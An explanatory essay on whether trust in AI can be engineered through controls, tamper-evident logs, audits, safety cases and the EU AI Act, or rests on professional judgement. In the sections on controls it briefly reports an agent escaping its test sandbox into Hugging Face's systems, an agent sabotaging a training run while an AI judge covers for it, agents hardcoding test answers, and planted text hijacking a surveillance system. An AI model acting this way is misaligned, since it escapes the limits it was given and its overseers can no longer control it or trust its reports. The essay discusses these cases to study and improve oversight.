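# Whether trust in AI systems can be engineered through design and audit or depends on human judgement

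## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean

Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and economists all study trust in AI systems. They ask when people have good reason to act on a machine's work that they cannot check for themselves. People faced this problem long before computers, since few clients know enough to check the work of an auditor or a lawyer, and few patients can check a doctor's. The professions have therefore had a long time to try out answers, and much of the evidence on what works comes from them.

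Suppose a doctor advises a seventy-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat to take a blood thinner, which lowers his risk of a stroke but raises his risk of a serious bleed. He has not read the trials, and could not weigh them against his own medical history if he had. If he takes the drug and has no stroke, he still won't know whether the drug prevented one. Now suppose an AI system with access to his records gives the same advice. What would justify acting on it in either case? With the doctor, he can point to things such as her licence, a friend's recommendation, the fact that patients can sue a careless doctor, and his impression that she cares what happens to him. It is not obvious which of these have a counterpart for the AI system, or which of them gave him good reason to listen to the doctor.

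### Trust and reliance

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something without full proof that it will do as expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a guarantee of good behaviour would remove the need for trust, and past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains somebody, the less they trust them. For example, a patient who checks every prescription with a second doctor may be sensible to do so, but does not much trust the first doctor.

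Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, with no assumption of goodwill or duty. In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted on his habits and not on his good will. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another person's good will, and a breach of it leaves the truster "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* corrects a common shortened version of this test that counts every breach of trust as a betrayal, since Baier's wording allows that the truster may be let down without being betrayed.

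If the patient's doctor chose the drug because its maker paid her, she betrayed him. If she was in a hurry and skipped a page of his history, she let him down. If the AI system missed the same page, he would be disappointed, as he would be by a stopped clock. If he felt betrayed, it would be by a person, perhaps the developer or the hospital manager who bought the system. Some writers, including Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, conclude from this that people can only rely on AI and should keep the word "trust" for those behind it.

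The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections to using good will to distinguish trust from reliance. People arguably trust strangers without presuming any good will on their part, so good will may not be necessary for trust. It may not be sufficient either, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. These objections are a reason to leave good will out of the definition of trust and to treat what separates trust from reliance as an open question.

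Researchers on automation distinguish trust from reliance differently. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that the attitude influences. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Figures on how many people use an AI system therefore measure reliance and are weak evidence of trust.

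### Trustworthiness, and trust that fits it

Trustworthiness belongs to the party being trusted. It consists of the qualities that make trust well placed, chiefly competence, honesty and reliability. Trust can easily exist without trustworthiness, and the reverse is also true. In a 2009 lecture the philosopher Onora O'Neill cited a British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures describe respondents' attitudes and do not show whether a particular doctor is honest. O'Neill observed in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness or their schemes fail.

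O'Neill concluded that no direct method can obtain trust, because the other party gives or withholds it. A professional or a company can only be trustworthy and provide evidence that helps others to judge whether they are. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026), the computer scientist Jade Alglave applies this point to AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. Alglave's example is a grandmother who must renew her passport through such an agent. Its builders cannot make her trust it, and can at most give her a justification for relying on it.

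Writers use the word "trustworthiness" in incompatible ways. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it sometimes means a system's real qualities and sometimes users' perception of them. Only the real qualities will protect the man with the irregular heartbeat. Alglave quotes a third definition, from the US standards agency NIST, under which an entity is trustworthy when "sufficient evidence exists to support its claimed trustworthiness". By that definition, an excellent system that nobody has tested is not trustworthy. It seems clearer to say that the system is trustworthy but nobody can know it yet.

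Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with actual trustworthiness. Lee and See describe the harm done by both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

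A person's trust can also match the facts by luck. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore judge trust by its cause. On their account, a person trusts an AI system when they see a risk, accept it, and believe that the system will keep to a "contract", meaning some expected behaviour such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. The trust is warranted if it results from the system's ability to keep that contract. In their example of unwarranted trust, a user trusts a model because its interface is polished. The user will often be right, because well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But if someone made the model worse without changing the interface, the user would trust it just as much.

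One proposed way to test whether trust is warranted is to measure users' trust in a system, make the system better or worse, and then measure their trust again. How much their trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. Researchers can run this experiment with a group of users in a laboratory, but a patient can't, because he sees his doctor or AI system at only one level of quality and has a single decision to make.

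Jacovi and Miller compare two routes to warranted trust in AI with the ways a doctor earns it. A doctor may show her reasoning by citing respectable studies, or she may have a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous examinations. The first route corresponds to an explanation of how an AI system reached its output, and the second to the system's results on test cases. An explanation does little for a patient who can't recognise good reasoning about blood thinners. Test results help him only if the tests included cases like his, which he can't judge either. An expert could judge this for him, but he would then have to decide which expert to trust, and they acknowledge that this is a question about trust between people.

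### Credence goods and the limits of the market

The patient is buying what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, contrasts such goods with clothes, which shoppers can inspect before paying, and wine, which they can learn about by drinking it. The seller of a credence good typically knows what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot verify afterwards what she got (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020).

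*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three things that can then go wrong. The expert may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the case requires (overtreatment), or bill for a more expensive job than the one done (overcharging). The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is consistent with surgeons overtreating people who cannot tell whether they need an operation, although doctors' families may also differ from other patients in health or in willingness to have surgery.

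Their paper opens by advising motorists to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The part shows that he did not charge for a replacement he never made, but only a customer who knows what a worn part looks like can tell whether it needed replacing. A record of what an AI system did has the same limit. In their model, a market can keep experts honest on its own only under fairly narrow conditions. Customers must be much alike, it must be far cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the repair, and either the customer must be able to verify the type of treatment or the law must make the expert liable for an inadequate one.

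In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that medicine falls short of what a market needs. He began with the odd behaviour of American doctors as sellers. They rarely advertised or competed openly on price, few hospitals were run for profit, and the law barred anyone without a licence from practising. Arrow traced nearly all of this to uncertainty. Patients buy information in the form of skilled care, but a patient who knew enough to value that information would already have it. Patients also learn little from experience, because severe illness does not strike the same person often enough.

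In theory, if patients had insurance that let them pay only according to results, the doctor's superior knowledge would not worry them. Arrow argued that other institutions grew up because no such insurance existed. The patient "replaces direct observation by generalized belief in the ability of the physician". The doctor takes on a social obligation to use her knowledge for the patient's benefit, and avoids appearing to seek profit. Licensing reduces the patient's doubt about quality by keeping untrained people out.

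Arrow called the paper exploratory, and some of the same facts have a rival explanation, which is that doctors restrict entry to their profession to keep their own incomes up. Arrow found this less plausible, arguing that the restrictions needed public pressure behind them. But he conceded in a footnote that licensing guarantees only training, not good performance later as medicine changes. This limitation is more serious for AI systems, because their developers can replace the model behind a familiar name at any time.

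### What a check is worth

Several tools are meant to make up for what the buyer cannot see. A control is a technical or procedural limit that prevents, detects or contains a failure, such as a rule that a pharmacist must approve every prescription before it goes out. An audit trail is a record of actions and decisions that lets a later reviewer reconstruct what happened. An audit is an independent examination of claims or practices against a stated standard. Assurance is evidence, and a conclusion drawn from it, that lets outsiders rely on a claim they cannot check. O'Neill treats audit as a source of indirect evidence about trustworthiness, but doubts that much auditing works well in practice.

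All of these cost money, and a simple sum shows when the most obvious of them, a person's check of each output, is worth the price. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output takes effect, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one check. On average a check saves d × p × L, so it is worth making when

d × p × L > c

Suppose that an error costs a clinic 10,000, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each check costs 50. If the AI system is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves 0.8 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 80 on average, which is more than it costs, so the clinic should check. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, a check saves only 8 on average, and the clinic should stop checking. The break-even error rate is 0.625%.

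The improved system cuts the clinic's average cost per case from 70, made up of 50 for the check and 20 for errors the reviewer missed, to 10. But over 10,000 cases it still makes about ten errors, which cost 100,000 in total, and nobody is checking for them. If the clinic uses the system for work in which each error costs 100,000, a check is again worth 80 per case, more than the 50 it costs, and the clinic should bring the reviewer back.

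For work of a given importance, then, people check better systems less, and reasonably so. But leaving a system unchecked still needs a justification. To use the formula, the clinic has to know the error rate p, which it cannot tell from the system itself. It could estimate p by checking the system's output for a while. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, it would need about 600 checks in a row that found no errors to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below break-even. Those checks would cost 30,000, and the clinic would have to start again if the developer changed the model. A large clinic might pay for this. The man with the irregular heartbeat has only one decision to make, so he cannot test the system this way. He needs somebody else's assurance that the error rate is low, or somebody who will take responsibility if it is not.

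A driver crossing a bridge relies on the bridge and, less directly, on the engineers who "stand behind" it, as Nickel's *Trust in engineering* puts it. People rely on most technology in this way, but they disagree about who or what should stand behind an AI system. One view is that developers can build trust into a system through design, records, controls and independent audit that give outsiders sound evidence. Another is that trust rests on the judgement and reputation of people who must answer for the advice, whatever tools they used to reach it. A third is that neither will work unless institutions such as licensing, liability and insurance penalise people for careless work.

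## The case that trust can be built into systems

Engineers who think trust can be built into AI systems often begin with human failings. A doctor at the end of a long shift may favour the drug she prescribed last, and may give two similar patients different advice without noticing. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that institutions exist partly because individual judgement is unreliable, and that a patient's confidence in a doctor is partly confidence in the profession and the hospital. If so, patients don't rely on the doctor's judgement alone, and engineers might build similar support around a machine.

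An AI system is also easier to examine than a doctor. A tester can give it the same case a thousand times overnight, changing only the patient's name or age, and see whether the advice changes. This wouldn't work with a doctor, because she would remember her earlier answers. The system's developer can also limit what it is able to do and, at least in principle, record everything it does.

DeBardeleben argues mainly from deterrence. A scientist who loosens a check to make a failed simulation look successful knows that the shortcut may damage her career. An AI system has no career, so no comparable risk deters it. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, and a court can make its owner pay, but something still has to prevent the bad action. DeBardeleben concludes that the missing discipline has to come from how people set up the system.

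The volume of AI output strengthens the case. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that programmers cannot inspect all the code that AI agents now write, and that requiring them to would wear them out. They propose that programmers instead inspect the evidence for relying on the code, such as the reasons for key decisions and the points where the agent was unsure. This is a vision paper with no experiment. The proposal's clear weakness is that the agent may supply much of this evidence itself, and controls are more convincing when the evidence comes from another source.

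### Controls on what a system does

Most engineering controls act on one of the quantities in the clinic's sum: the error rate p, the loss L from an error, or the share d of errors that a reviewer catches.

Testing before release estimates how often a system will make errors. It works well when errors are fairly common and the test cases resemble real ones, but badly when the tolerable error rate is tiny. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed an architect of driver-assistance software whose target was one failure in 100 million hours. To be 95% confident of meeting it, testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, equivalent to a thousand cars driving day and night for 34 years. Simulation is faster, but someone must then show that the simulator resembles real driving conditions.

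Test scores can also mislead. Other interviewees mentioned models that had seen the test questions during training, and agents that passed a test by writing the expected answers into the program. A result applies only to the version tested. One engineer described colleagues who extended the autonomy of an underwater vehicle without repeating the tests. In a controlled trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and tripped its kill switch.

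Narrow permissions limit L. If the clinic's AI system can draft a prescription but cannot issue one, a wrong draft does no harm until a person acts on it. DeBardeleben suggests that a modest model confined to a queue of proposed changes may be safer than a better model with direct access. But a system needs some authority to be useful, and permissions do not determine how well it uses that authority. In DeBardeleben's example, an agent rescuing a failed physics simulation needs permission to change the settings, but that permission also lets it make the run finish by switching off the diagnostic that shows what went wrong.

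The barrier can also fail. In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben observes that the agent was still pursuing its assigned objective.

Separating the part of a system that proposes an action from the part that approves it should raise d. A telecoms architect told Bosch and colleagues that one AI system should not produce both the code and the guardrails, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only testers of their own work: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should."

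A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If each catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% still get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. AI models that learned from similar data may well fail in the same ways. DeBardeleben cites a simulated experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing the agent's actions did not report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A useful second reviewer therefore needs different information, a different task or a different design. Even then, DeBardeleben says, the arrangement reduces risk but does not prove trustworthiness.

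Monitoring continues the test after release, under real conditions, and is most useful when failures show up quickly. A manager at an aviation software firm found AI most valuable in recovering from disruptions, where feedback arrives in seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. Failures in medical advice often take even longer to appear. A clinic would have to track strokes and bleeds among thousands of patients to notice that the advice had become worse on average. Monitoring single actions can also miss gradual change. Each extension of an agent's authority may look reasonable, and only a reviewer who looks at the whole sequence will notice how much that authority has grown.

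Making actions reversible also reduces L, provided somebody notices the error in time. The clinic can withdraw a draft, but not a dose the patient has swallowed. Reversing an error can also do harm. When testers at a defence company planted text that made a ship-surveillance system talk about puppies, the only remedy was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned.

### What a tamper-evident record proves

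Controls are of little use to outsiders who cannot tell whether anyone applied them, so much of the engineering work concerns records. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string, or fingerprint. A small change to the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

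h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

Suppose the clinic's AI system writes three entries about one patient. The first has no entry before it, so the calculation starts from a fixed value, h(0). The fingerprints below are made up, and real ones are much longer.

| n | Entry | h(n) as first written | h(n) after a change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Kidney test read: normal | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:01 Recommended 5 mg twice a day | a40b | 19d2 |
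| 3 | 09:05 Pharmacist approved | 3e97 | c85f |

The patient later has a serious bleed, and a manager changes the dose in entry 2 to 2.5 mg. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 7c1e for entry 1, which matches the record, but 19d2 for entry 2, where the record has a40b. The manager could overwrite a40b with 19d2, but h(3) was calculated from a40b, so entry 3 would no longer match. To hide the change, the manager has to replace every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards.

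Someone with full access to the record can easily rewrite it and leave a chain of fingerprints with no break. The auditor can detect the rewrite only if someone outside the clinic kept a copy of the original last fingerprint, 3e97, and can show that it is now c85f. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes such a log for AI agents, states this limit and provides a way to store the latest fingerprint elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also warns that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator controls the log.

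Now suppose that nobody changed anything, but the system misread an abnormal kidney test, so Entry 1 was false when the system wrote it. The fingerprints all still match, because H works on whatever text it receives. They would also match if the pharmacist had approved the dose without looking at it, or if the system had sent a second recommendation to another patient and written no entry at all. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that places fingerprints on a public blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

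Even a complete and truthful record does not establish whether the advice was right. Perhaps the kidney test was normal and the pharmacist read everything carefully, but a man with this history of bleeding still should not have had the drug. The record helps a second doctor reach that conclusion because it contains the information the system was given, but she also has to know the medicine.

Reconstructing an agent's actions after an incident is still very useful. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records in this way, but the delay is unlikely to be the main reason the others do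 not.

### Making a system auditable

The idea that designers should prepare a system for later checking is older than AI agents. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll and co-authors, argued that publishing a program was neither necessary nor sufficient for the public to check its decisions. An agency could instead commit to its decision rule in advance, as if in a sealed envelope, and later use cryptography to prove, without revealing the rule, that it had applied it to each case. In 2020 Brundage and co-authors proposed institutional, software and hardware mechanisms, including audit trails, that would let others verify the claims AI developers make about their own work.

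Later writers call this property auditability. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define it as the capacity of a system, including how people develop and run it, to be independently evaluated against set standards. Their definition does not require anyone to be able to explain how the model works, so an auditor could compare the clinic's AI advice with a national guideline, case by case. But the auditor would need documents and logs, and Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard documentation as slow and optional.

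Nian and colleagues argue that an AI agent cannot be accountable unless it can be audited. An auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible, and must know that the evidence is intact. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log that contains only the final email makes this look like an ordinary approved message. They also prove that if a rule requires prior approval and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other entries it contains.

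*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this to statements that companies make about their agents. To be auditable, a claim must specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding whether the claim is true. "Our agent is safe" does not meet these requirements. "A person approves every external email" is better but still too vague, and Zhao uses an invented case to make it precise.

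The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had a permission that named the recipient and the file, and that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. Three systems keep separate records: the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway through which every external email must pass. The three records match for one email, which a person approved at 10:02:11 and which went out four seconds later. For another, sent to a press address, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim. For a third email, the server's log for that hour is lost, so the auditor cannot decide whether the claim holds.

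Comparing the records can reveal an omission that a hash chain would miss. If an agent leaves an email out of its own log, the gateway will still have a record of a delivery with no matching entry. This works only if the action passes through a second system and the operator does not control every record. Zhao also says that none of the three logs can show what the person who approved the email understood. The log can show that she approved it at 10:02:11, but not whether she opened the attachment.

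### Safety cases

A system can have good controls and records and still be unsafe, because they may not cover every way it can fail. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides that overall claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

For example, the clinic's overall claim might be that its AI system is safe enough to draft advice on blood thinners. The clinic could support this with test results showing that 1% of drafts are wrong, a trial in which the pharmacist caught 80% of planted errors, and delivery logs showing that no advice reaches a patient without approval. On these figures, about 0.2% of patients would receive wrong advice.

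A critic can now challenge specific points. The test patients may have been younger than the clinic's own. The pharmacist may be better at catching planted errors than the more plausible ones the system makes, or may grow careless after months of correct drafts. There may also be a danger that nobody thought of, such as a herbal remedy that appears in no patient's records. Even if the 0.2% figure is right, somebody has to decide whether it is low enough.

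This openness to criticism is the method's main advantage over a list of controls. Its main weakness is that the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed, so readers need the expertise to find the gaps or an independent reviewer who has it. For advanced AI, the evidence may also be unavailable. The driver-assistance architect told Bosch and colleagues that "we don't have the tools or methodologies to have assurance cases", using the broader term for such arguments.

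### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act turns several of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and education. An AI system can also count as high-risk if it is part of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 12 does not mention tamper-evidence, so an ordinary database that the provider can edit would apparently satisfy it. Zhao points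 out that the article also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

The Act also requires a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who performs it. For most Annex III uses, including hiring and education, the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lays out. Article 43 does not provide for outside bodies to evaluate these systems, although Verma and colleagues describe them as doing so. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose between its own check and one by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. Otherwise,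 it must use a notified body. AI in medical devices and other Annex I products goes through the assessment that already applies to the product.

A provider's check of its own system is not an audit, because the examiner is not independent. The check may still make the provider more careful, and regulators can later ask for the documents. The Act also partly addresses the problem that a developer can replace the model behind a familiar name, by requiring a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. Changes to a learning system are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the start.

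None of the high-risk duties on logging applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The new dates also apply to the requirements that a conformity assessment tests, although the postponement does not name the section that contains Article 43. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national bodies to oversee the assessments. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

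Companies can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO, the international standards organisation, describes as the first international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI. According to a summary by the Estonian standards body EVS, the standard covers leadership, risk assessment, monitoring and correction of faults. The certification company DQS describes a two-stage independent audit, followed by a certificate and periodic checks. ISO (2025) wrote a further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the certifiers.

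Certification is therefore independent, unlike a provider's own assessment, but it supports a different claim. A certificate is evidence that a company has a sound process for managing AI risks. The man with the irregular heartbeat would learn little from it about how often the company's system gives wrong advice on blood thinners.

### How practitioners establish trustworthiness

The September 2026 study by Bosch and colleagues gives some idea of how organisations combine these methods. In March and April 2026, research teams in Sweden, Italy and the United States interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in telecoms, defence, cars, aviation, banking, energy, government and business software. The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. They differed on how to establish that a system built on generative AI, whose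 output varies from one run to the next, meets this description.

The researchers identified four approaches, and many organisations used more than one:

| Approach | How people establish trustworthiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | They measure results in use and respond to feedback | Harm may occur before anyone detects a failure |
| Engineering | They work through staged tests, quality gates and risk analysis | The methods for AI are still unfinished |
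| Statistical | They accept some variation and check that results stay within set bounds | Customers struggle to say what bounds are acceptable |
| Containment | They treat the model as untrusted and build protection around it | Duplicate models and separate data are expensive |

The aviation manager took the operational approach, noting that airlines had relied for decades on scheduling software they could not see inside. That is reasonable for crew scheduling, where a poor schedule causes complaints and planners can correct it. The driver-assistance architect could not do the same, because the feedback would have come from crashes. An official running a government's digital services chose containment, keeping citizens' real personal data out of the language model. That protects privacy even if the model is unreliable, but it does not make the model's answers correct.

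Eighteen interviews cannot show how common each approach is, and the researchers did not seek a representative sample. They found participants through their own contacts, through recommendations and by contacting organisations in neglected fields directly. They used AI to help summarise the interviews, but checked the summaries and took quotations from the transcripts. More importantly for the case that trust can be built into systems, they recorded practitioners' accounts of their own work but did not measure whether organisations using one approach had fewer failures than those using another.

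The interviews also show how much these organisations still depend on people. One bank required human involvement in all its AI systems, and nearly all interviewees said some form of human review was the current default. At the business software firms, the work of checking AI output was growing faster than the staff's capacity to do it. Several interviewees worried that junior engineers who relied on AI would never learn enough to recognise a bad answer.

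## The case that trust rests on professional judgement and reputation

Tests, logs and approvals are of little use at a firm where nobody can recognise a bad answer, because people have to decide what to test and notice what is wrong with the results. Those who think trust rests on professional judgement therefore see controls as useful tools for skilled people who must answer for the result. On this view, a client should ask who those people are and what they would lose by being careless.

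### Who checks the checkers

The oldest argument for this view is that checking leads to a regress. O'Neill (2002) stated it briefly in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a Reith Lecture broadcast on BBC radio. Suppose the man with the irregular heartbeat doubts the clinic's claim that a pharmacist approves every draft its AI system writes, so the clinic hires an auditor to confirm it. The auditor's report helps him only if the auditor was competent and honest. A regulator could inspect the auditors, but then the man would depend on the regulator. Each new checker could fail in the same ways, and since nobody can add checkers for ever, the last one goes unchecked. O'Neill asked of auditors, examiners and the police, "but are they trustworthy?", and concluded that "at some point we just have to trust".

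An engineer can accept all of this and still argue that checking greatly reduces the trust required. If the clinic keeps an ordinary log, the patient has to trust everyone who can edit it. If it instead keeps a hash chain and deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside body, the patient can rely on the log's integrity by trusting only that body to keep one short string safe. With copies at three unconnected bodies, the clinic would have to corrupt all three to hide a change. If each had a one in ten chance of being corrupted, independently of the others, the chance of all three being corrupted would be one in a thousand.

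A chain of trust can also start from something an ordinary person can see. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, which develops O'Neill's lectures, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "litmus test" for a result that non-experts can correctly recognise as a mark of expertise. Anyone can see that a bridge has stayed up, which is a good reason to trust its engineers. Nguyen extends the chain using an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. The engineers can judge materials scientists, who can judge applied physicists, who can judge theoretical physicists. Someone who understands none of these fields therefore has an indirect reason to trust all of them. Every link still depends on trust, and Nguyen concedes that this leaves the outsider profoundly vulnerable.

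The regress therefore shows only that some trust is always needed, not how little would be enough. It also does not particularly favour professional judgement, since the keeper of a fingerprint needs honesty but hardly any judgement. Judgement is needed to decide whether the advice was right, because checking a fingerprint does not establish that.

### Skill that rules do not capture

A written standard could settle whether to trust a doctor only if it contained everything a good doctor knows. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to doubt that any standard could. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that people can recognise a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how, and he thought skilled work was full of such knowledge. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön studied how architects, psychotherapists and other professionals work.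 He argued that real cases rarely arrive as textbook problems, and that much of a professional's skill lies in working out what the problem is while dealing with it.

Nguyen takes a similar account from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Beginners follow clear rules, but gradually stop relying on them as they gain experience and become experts. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is seriously ill from the combination of its skin tone, movements, eye contact and other signs. She may be able to name only some of these signs when asked to justify her judgement.

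On this argument, experts' decisions draw partly on perceptions they cannot put into words, so no guideline or log contains everything that makes those decisions good. An auditor who compares the decisions with such a document may mark experts down for departing from it when they were right to do so. Experts who follow the document to avoid this give up part of their skill and, as Nguyen puts it, have to "reason like beginners". A client who wants the full benefit of their skill must therefore leave them room to use it, which means trusting them.

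The history of the US Army Corps of Engineers suggests why outsiders often refuse to trust professional judgement. For more than a century, the Corps chose its projects by weighing many considerations, most of which it did not express in numbers. Then Congress began to oversee it directly, and members accused it of favouring some places over others. The engineers could not refute this by appealing to their experience, because a biased engineer would have said the same. They turned to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's expected gains and losses in money, because Congress could audit the calculation. Nguyen takes this history from Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), which rejects the explanation that engineers simply like numbers.

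Porter's history explains why people demanded numbers, but it does not show that the numbers led to better projects. Cost-benefit analysis tended to neglect anything without a price. Still, the history exposes a gap in the argument from tacit skill, which establishes that such skill exists but does not help a client identify who has it. Nguyen cites research in which juries gave more weight to an expert witness's show of confidence than to real expertise, and mentions critics who think Dreyfus overlooked experts' biases. A client choosing a doctor needs some evidence that her unexplained judgements tend to be right. The obvious evidence is how her patients fared, and collecting it is a form of checking.

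The argument also separates people from machines less clearly than it once did. Older computer programs followed written rules, much as Dreyfus's beginners do. Current AI systems learn from examples, and their developers cannot write out the rules behind a particular answer. If good results justify trusting a paediatrician who can't fully explain her judgements, they seem to justify relying on an AI system with equally good results. Defenders of professional judgement need another difference between the two, most likely that the paediatrician must answer for her mistakes.

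### Work that bends towards the record

O'Neill complains that audit is incomplete and that it can also make the work it examines worse. An auditor can examine only what leaves a trace, so audits tend to measure what is easy to record. People whose funding or career depends on their score have reason to raise it, which takes effort away from their other work. When raising the score conflicts with doing good work, they often choose the score.

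O'Neill took her examples from British public services. Schools had reason to choose the examination board with the easiest papers, and hospitals had reason to favour the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest. The police had to prepare each case so thoroughly that they could prepare fewer. In a later lecture, O'Neill described consent forms so complex that patients could not understand them. The patient's signature protects the doctor from liability, and the file records informed consent that the patient never gave. Similarly, if an auditor counts how many drafts a pharmacist has approved, the clinic can reach 100% by having the pharmacist approve everything quickly.

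In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He attributed this spread to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations increasingly formalised their work to make it auditable, but the public expected more from these audits than auditors could deliver.

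According to Nguyen, such oversight can affect experts to different degrees. When it is lax, experts act as before and invent acceptable reasons for the paperwork. O'Neill had worried mainly about this kind of deception. When overseers can check for themselves, experts stop doing things they cannot justify to outsiders, even if those things are right. In the worst case, experts adopt the overseers' measure as their own goal. Sociologists who studied American law schools found that administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values, but within a decade most seemed to treat ranking well as their main aim.

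A measure can make success look like failure. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A government that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its rating would fall. AI systems also respond to how they are measured. For example, coding agents passed a test by writing the expected answers into the program.

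Nguyen chose cases to give "the starkest illustration" of the problem, so they cannot show how often oversight does more harm than good. Power later made a similar criticism of his own thesis. In *The audit society* (2000), an essay subtitled "second thoughts", he accepted that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers had yet to show that the growth of audit extended beyond Britain. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he took up three weaknesses that critics had found in his book: it relied too much on Britain, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable" (choose cases because they show the effect in question), and it described no mechanism that would keep audit going once everyone had complained about it.

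Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, proposed that producing an audit trail shapes the people who produce it, so that they become disposed to go on producing it. This could explain why audit keeps growing despite widespread criticism. It does not imply that audit is harmful, and Power concluded that accounting and auditing do not inherently destroy value and may add to it. This conclusion is a considerable retreat from the view that audit itself damages work.

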